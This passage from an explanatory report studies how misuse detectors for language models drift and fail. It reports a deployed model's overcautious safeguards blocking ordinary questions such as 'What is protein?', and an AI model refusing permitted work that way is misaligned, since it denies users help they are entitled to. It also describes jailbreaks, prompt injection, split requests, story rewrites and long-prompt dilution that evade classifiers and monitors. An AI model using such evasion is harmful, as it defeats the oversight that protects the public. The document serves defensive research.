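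Some of the guarantee remains, however. Suppose the service knows its clean distribution, d is 10, and it always finds out when a verdict was wrong. On a day with a million cases, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes if reviewers can take every case on which it abstains. Each abstention they cannot review adds at most one more mistake. If attackers insert 1,500 cases, a team with 2,000 reviews a day can almost certainly take all the abstentions, since only about two of them will be on clean cases. If attackers insert 10,000, the limit rises to about 8,480. Measures that make cases harder to insert, such as limits per account, would therefore strengthen the guarantee as well as protect the queue.

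## Misuse of language models

Companies screen requests to their public language models, and often the models' answers, for misuse such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get past this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. A separate detector therefore has to catch the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer.

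Proofs about drifting threats need something to stay fixed, but in language-model traffic at least five things can change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | Users start pasting in whole programs | The false positive rate moves |
| Attack wording | A new jailbreak spreads on a forum | Recall falls |
| Harmful aims | Requests for weapons software join requests for scam emails | The training data lack examples |
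| The model's abilities | The model can now read and send email | New kinds of cases appear |
| The policy on misuse | The company restricts research it used to allow | Old labels become wrong |

Unlike a new jailbreak, a new policy can change the correct label of an earlier request. A company may also change its policy as its models become more capable, forbidding help that was harmless when the models were too weak to give it properly. The best data on change over time concern attack wording, because public websites recorded which jailbreaks were popular and when.

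### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested whether a jailbreak detector goes out of date. (Annabella Chow is not the Chow of *Drift Forensics*.) Their data run from February to December 2023 and contain 19,650 benign requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and about 3,900 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

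The other 3,000 are simulated. The website JailbreakChat listed jailbreaks and let users vote on them, and the Internet Archive saved 188 copies of its data. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from these copies and drew ten a day. About half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured templates that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. A template could enter the data only from the day its vote total peaked. The researchers added a different harmful request to each template so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

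A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was fine-tuned as a detector on the first month of data and tested on later data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, averaging about 4%. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels lowered the average to 0.3%, and the rate was still 0.3% in the last month. Retraining on correct labels for every case did no better.

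The rising miss rate is evidence against stationarity, since a detector trained on one month should do about as well in any other if the distribution never changes. The exact size of the rise is less certain, because the fixed detector's average had a margin of error of two percentage points over ten training runs, and the result for the last month comes from a single run. The simulation is also built so that new templates will appear, although their timing and popularity come from real votes.

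### Why retraining without new labels worked

Piet and colleagues found that the fixed detector's confidence on jailbreaks declined slowly, and self-training can keep up with gradual drift. Each week's detector could therefore label the next week's attacks almost perfectly and learn from them before the attacks changed much more.

This failed when the detector started with too few human labels or learned only from uncertain cases. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%. Without retraining, this share was 2.0% whether the detector started with a week or a month of labels.

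| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Missed with self-labels | Missed with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly, all cases | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly, all cases | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly, all cases | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain half | 2.2% | – |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain tenth | 3.2% | – |

In the last two rows, the detector labelled the uncertain cases itself, and its labels are most likely to be wrong where its confidence is lowest, so these results do not show that reviewers should avoid uncertain cases. Piet and colleagues did not test having people label a small number of these cases, which a team with a fixed review budget could do.

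Jailbreaks also make up about one in six cases in the data, which makes self-training much easier. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 benign requests as jailbreaks, against nearly 3,900 real ones. At the invented service with 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same error rates would give 999 false labels and 997 true ones, so about half of the cases labelled harmful in the new training data would be benign. A stricter threshold would remove some of the false labels, but probably also the newest attacks, which the detector is least confident about.

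The detector can therefore follow slow drift without new labels, at least in this dataset. The result is weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because the study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. Jailbreak writers in 2023 probably responded to the safety training of the models they used, but none of them had a reason to get past this detector. An attacker who had one could look for a sudden change that the weekly updates would not follow.

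### Testing what a prompt does

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that needs no training on jailbreaks. It looks for the effect of a prompt instead of its wording:

1. A moderation model checks whether the answer to the prompt was harmful. If not, the monitor stops there.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request it carries. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
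3. The monitor attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and gives them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector did better. However, the monitor's performance did not decline over the ten months, presumably because the effects of jailbreaks change less than their appearance.

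The difference between the monitor and the retrained detector was much larger for jailbreaks written by two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which were not in the data. Among the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, the monitor caught 51% of those from AutoDAN and 79% of those from GCG, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. Self-training had kept the detector up to date with only one kind of attack.

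The monitor could help reviewers find silent errors. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and the monitor caught three-quarters of these. But a 1% false positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms a day at the hypothetical service, five times its review budget. The monitor also detects only attacks that succeed, and it can miss a jailbreak written for one request, since the jailbreak may not work with the other ten.

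### Attackers who respond to enforcement

Evidence about adaptive attackers comes from companies' own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, scams and biological research.

Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the company traced the request to a reseller whose system automatically sent a competitor's model any prompt that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. Within weeks the work was continuing, and the write-ups now described the changes to the virus as a loss of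 function instead of a gain.

Other groups changed their prompts or the model they used. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that a group in Yemen split the development of missile software across separate conversations so that no single prompt revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests and missed others. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese developer Z.ai of using fake accounts to copy one Claude model's cyber abilities, then switching to another Claude model after Anthropic strengthened the first one's safeguards.

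These cases are good evidence that some attackers respond to the defence, so exchangeability is a poor assumption for them. The cases do not show how common such attackers are or how fast they adapt. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and it can report only what it detected.

A label can be hard to obtain even after a reviewer has seen the case. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that Anthropic could not always tell whether biological research was legitimate or meant to cause harm. A reviewer who sees only one conversation from a project split across several has even less information. The detector and the reviewer may both need to judge an account's whole history instead of a single request.

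### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A company can also train a detector for an attack before it has seen one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes detectors trained on synthetic conversations. Developers write rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden, and a language model generates examples from them. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for reviewers to label real attacks. Anthropic says the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

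*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to an earlier classifier system. The new system screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had found that the earlier system could miss harmful answers in disguised language because one of its classifiers received the answer without the request. More labels would not have solved this, since that classifier would still have lacked the request. The new classifier evaluates the request and the answer together.

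The final system works in two stages to reduce computation. A probe of the model's internal activations checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger language-model classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

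At the hypothetical service, these rates would mean 55,000 escalations and 500 flags a day. Escalations resemble referrals but go to another model, so computing power limits their number. Reviewers with a budget of 2,000 could examine all the flags but fewer than 4% of the escalations.

Participants in a bounty programme also tried to defeat the system by looking for attacks that would work on many questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the (usually eight) target questions.

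| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

These tests are much better evidence about adaptive attackers than a replay of old jailbreaks, but the counts of vulnerabilities are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounties, questions and protected models also differed between tests. Experts outside the programme found jailbreaks that worked across the questions against the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

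The refusal rates show that a threshold set on one collection of benign requests can have a different false positive rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on real traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls the ability to keep the intended rate "calibration transfer" and warns that curated prompts can differ greatly from what real users send. The difference favoured the operator here, but if the rate had risen to 0.4%, the invented service would have had 4,000 flags a day, twice as many as its reviewers can label.

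### Google's probes and very long prompts

When a language model gains a new ability, its detector can fail without any action by attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) develops probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It trains most of them on short prompts, but Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads). The paper tests the probes on harmful requests placed among large amounts of ordinary code.

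| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token, so a few harmful sentences in a long prompt hardly affect it. An attention probe can give some tokens more weight, but it had not learned to do this well enough for very long prompts. The selected probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt does not dilute the score of a harmful passage.

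Taking the highest score can also cause false positives, because a long benign prompt is more likely to contain a misleading passage. One design that did this missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a system that sends a prompt to a language model when the probe's score falls in a middle band. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

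None of this solved the problem of deliberate evasion. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They created the shifts in their test data on purpose, so the results show how a detector can fail after a change, but not how often such changes happen in Gemini's traffic.

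### Learning from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (2024) studies how much a detector can learn from a few examples of a jailbreak. A language model writes many variations of the observed attack, and the developers fine-tune the detector on them. The fine-tuning substantially reduced the success of both the observed type of attack and other types, but modestly increased refusals of benign requests. The variations were important when examples were scarce.

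This makes each human label more valuable, since one reviewed case can become many training examples, but it also multiplies the effect of a wrong label. If a reviewer mistakes a harmless style of role-play for an attack, the detector may learn from hundreds of variations of that mistake.

A detector that updates itself still has to detect an attack first. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector that updates only when an input lies far from its training data, relative to how spread out those data are. A research question with a harmful purpose but worded like thousands of harmless ones would therefore not trigger an update.

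*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm for the stream as a whole. The alarm compares the internal activations that incoming attacks produce with those of known types, and signals when the mix has changed enough to justify an investigation or new thresholds. Reviewers could use such an alarm to decide when to spend more time on new cases, but not to decide which policy to apply.

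### When the definition of misuse changes

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that the correct label of a prompt never changes. This is reasonable for ten months of general-purpose jailbreaks, but less so for borderline research. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards on some older models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. The newest models restrict a wide range of biological research that could be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. A virologist's question might therefore be acceptable under the old rules but forbidden under the new ones.

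The safeguards on one of these newer models, Claude Fable 5, also changed quickly after its release in June 2026. At launch, a hidden safeguard made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within days and made the restriction visible. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so there would be more false positives while the company improved its classifiers.

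Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the same week, the question "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model. Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a larger correction came in an August update, which in the company's tests cut by about 85% the number of times biology questions moved users to a weaker model.

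Some of these changes are not changes of policy. "What is protein?" was never misuse, so the detector was wrong about it. Anthropic also describes an adjustable safety margin, which it widened for Fable 5. The margin blocks some benign and low-risk requests to make harmful ones less likely to get through. Moving it changes the threshold but not the correct label.

An operator that reuses old labels needs to distinguish a new threshold, which leaves them valid, from a new policy, which can make some of them wrong. Suppose the invented service has 20,000 reviewed cases and a new policy changes 5% of the correct labels. If the operator can identify the affected cases, correcting them takes 1,000 reviews, or half a day. If it has to check every case, the work takes ten days, during which nobody reviews new threats.

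Updates also make flag counts a less reliable measure of attacks. If flags fell by 85% on the day of a release, the update would be the obvious explanation, but a real change in attacks that day would be almost impossible to detect. The operator could run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while and have people label a random sample of the cases where the versions disagree.

### Monitoring agents that use tools

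An agent is a language model that can read email, open web pages and use other software. Agents give attackers new ways to cause harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors for two of these. In a split request, the user divides a harmful task into steps that look harmless. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or email that the agent reads while working for an innocent user.

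The Oxford researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts. They took the tasks and attacks from existing research, and a language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' actions and nearly all the results. They tested 17 monitor configurations, some of which judged the content of the conversation while others judged the agent's actions.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns below give the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flagged at all, and the share that it first flagged at the right time, when it could flag at most 10% of benign transcripts.

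| Monitor | Split requests: AUC | Flagged | In time | Injections: AUC | Flagged | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current action only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Whole conversation, action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes evidence, then scores it | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The content monitor was the best at separating harmful from benign split requests but no better than guessing on injections. Even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of benign injection transcripts, so it could not meet the 10% limit. This is largely because the agent in the benign transcripts also receives a malicious instruction but refuses it. The attack therefore appears in both classes, and only the agent's action distinguishes them. An operator who wants to find attempted injections might find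 some of these false flags useful.

Even monitors that recognised almost every split request had trouble with timing. A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the attack. In one transcript, this period ran from when the agent decided to send a fraudulent email until it sent stolen data to the attacker. Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. For five of the monitors, Pramod and colleagues also accepted flags up to four messages before this period, which raised the share counted as timely by 14 to 27 percentage points.

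The labels for where harm began in the split requests are somewhat uncertain. A language model assigned them, and when a different model relabelled 40 transcripts, the two chose exactly the same message in only 67.5%. The timing scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose thresholds using the test data. With thresholds chosen in advance, the shares for split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

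The benchmark shows how badly a monitor can fail when a new ability opens a different route for attacks, even if the monitor was excellent on the old route. It does not measure drift over time, and Pramod and colleagues say that it does not show how monitors would withstand an intentional adversary.

### A 10% false positive rate at a million cases

The 10% limit on false positives would allow far more flags than the invented service could review. If each of its 1,000,000 cases were one agent transcript, a monitor at the limit would wrongly flag 99,900 of the 999,000 benign ones. If it also caught 94% of the 1,000 harmful transcripts, it would produce about 100,800 flags in total. With 2,000 reviews a day, the team could examine about one flag in 50, and if it chose them at random, it would find about 19 harmful transcripts.

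The monitor's flags would all fit within the review budget only if it flagged at most 0.2% of traffic, including the harmful cases. The published results do not show how many attacks it would catch at that rate. The benchmark is also too small to set such a threshold reliably. It has 583 benign transcripts of split requests and uses 90% of them for the test, so 0.2% of the test transcripts is about one.

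Pramod and colleagues point out that review capacity should determine the false positive rate an operator allows. A cascade could lower that rate by having a cheap monitor send the 10% it flags to a better one. The second monitor would have to dismiss at least 98% of what it received without dismissing many real attacks.

### What is known about human reviewers

Readers can estimate from published accounts how much work the automatic stages do, but not how much people do. Lykouris and Weng could give the numbers of reviewers and posts for Facebook. The main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the shares of Claude traffic escalated and refused, but not how many exchanges people review, how long that takes or how often reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's case studies show that its threat intelligence team investigates whole operations, which may take far longer than labelling one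 prompt. The number of published cases doesn't show how many the team could handle.

Users provide some labels without using the review budget. ClaudeDevs asks them to report requests that the safeguards flagged by mistake and says the reports help tune the classifiers. These labels are one-sided, because a user whose harmful request got through has no reason to report it. Tuning on them alone could reduce false positives while letting more harmful requests through unnoticed.

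Using language models as reviewers would increase review capacity, but their mistakes can be biased in one direction. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models labelled too little text as abusive, while models trained further on human feedback labelled too much. Reviewing more cases with the same model would not average out such errors. People would still need to check a sample of its decisions, including cases it had cleared.

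If the invented service had the same rates as the month of traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its small review team could check all 500 daily flags and have 1,500 reviews left. The team could use these on a random sample of the 54,500 exchanges that the second stage had cleared, or about one in 36, but would see none of the 945,000 exchanges that the probe had passed on its own.
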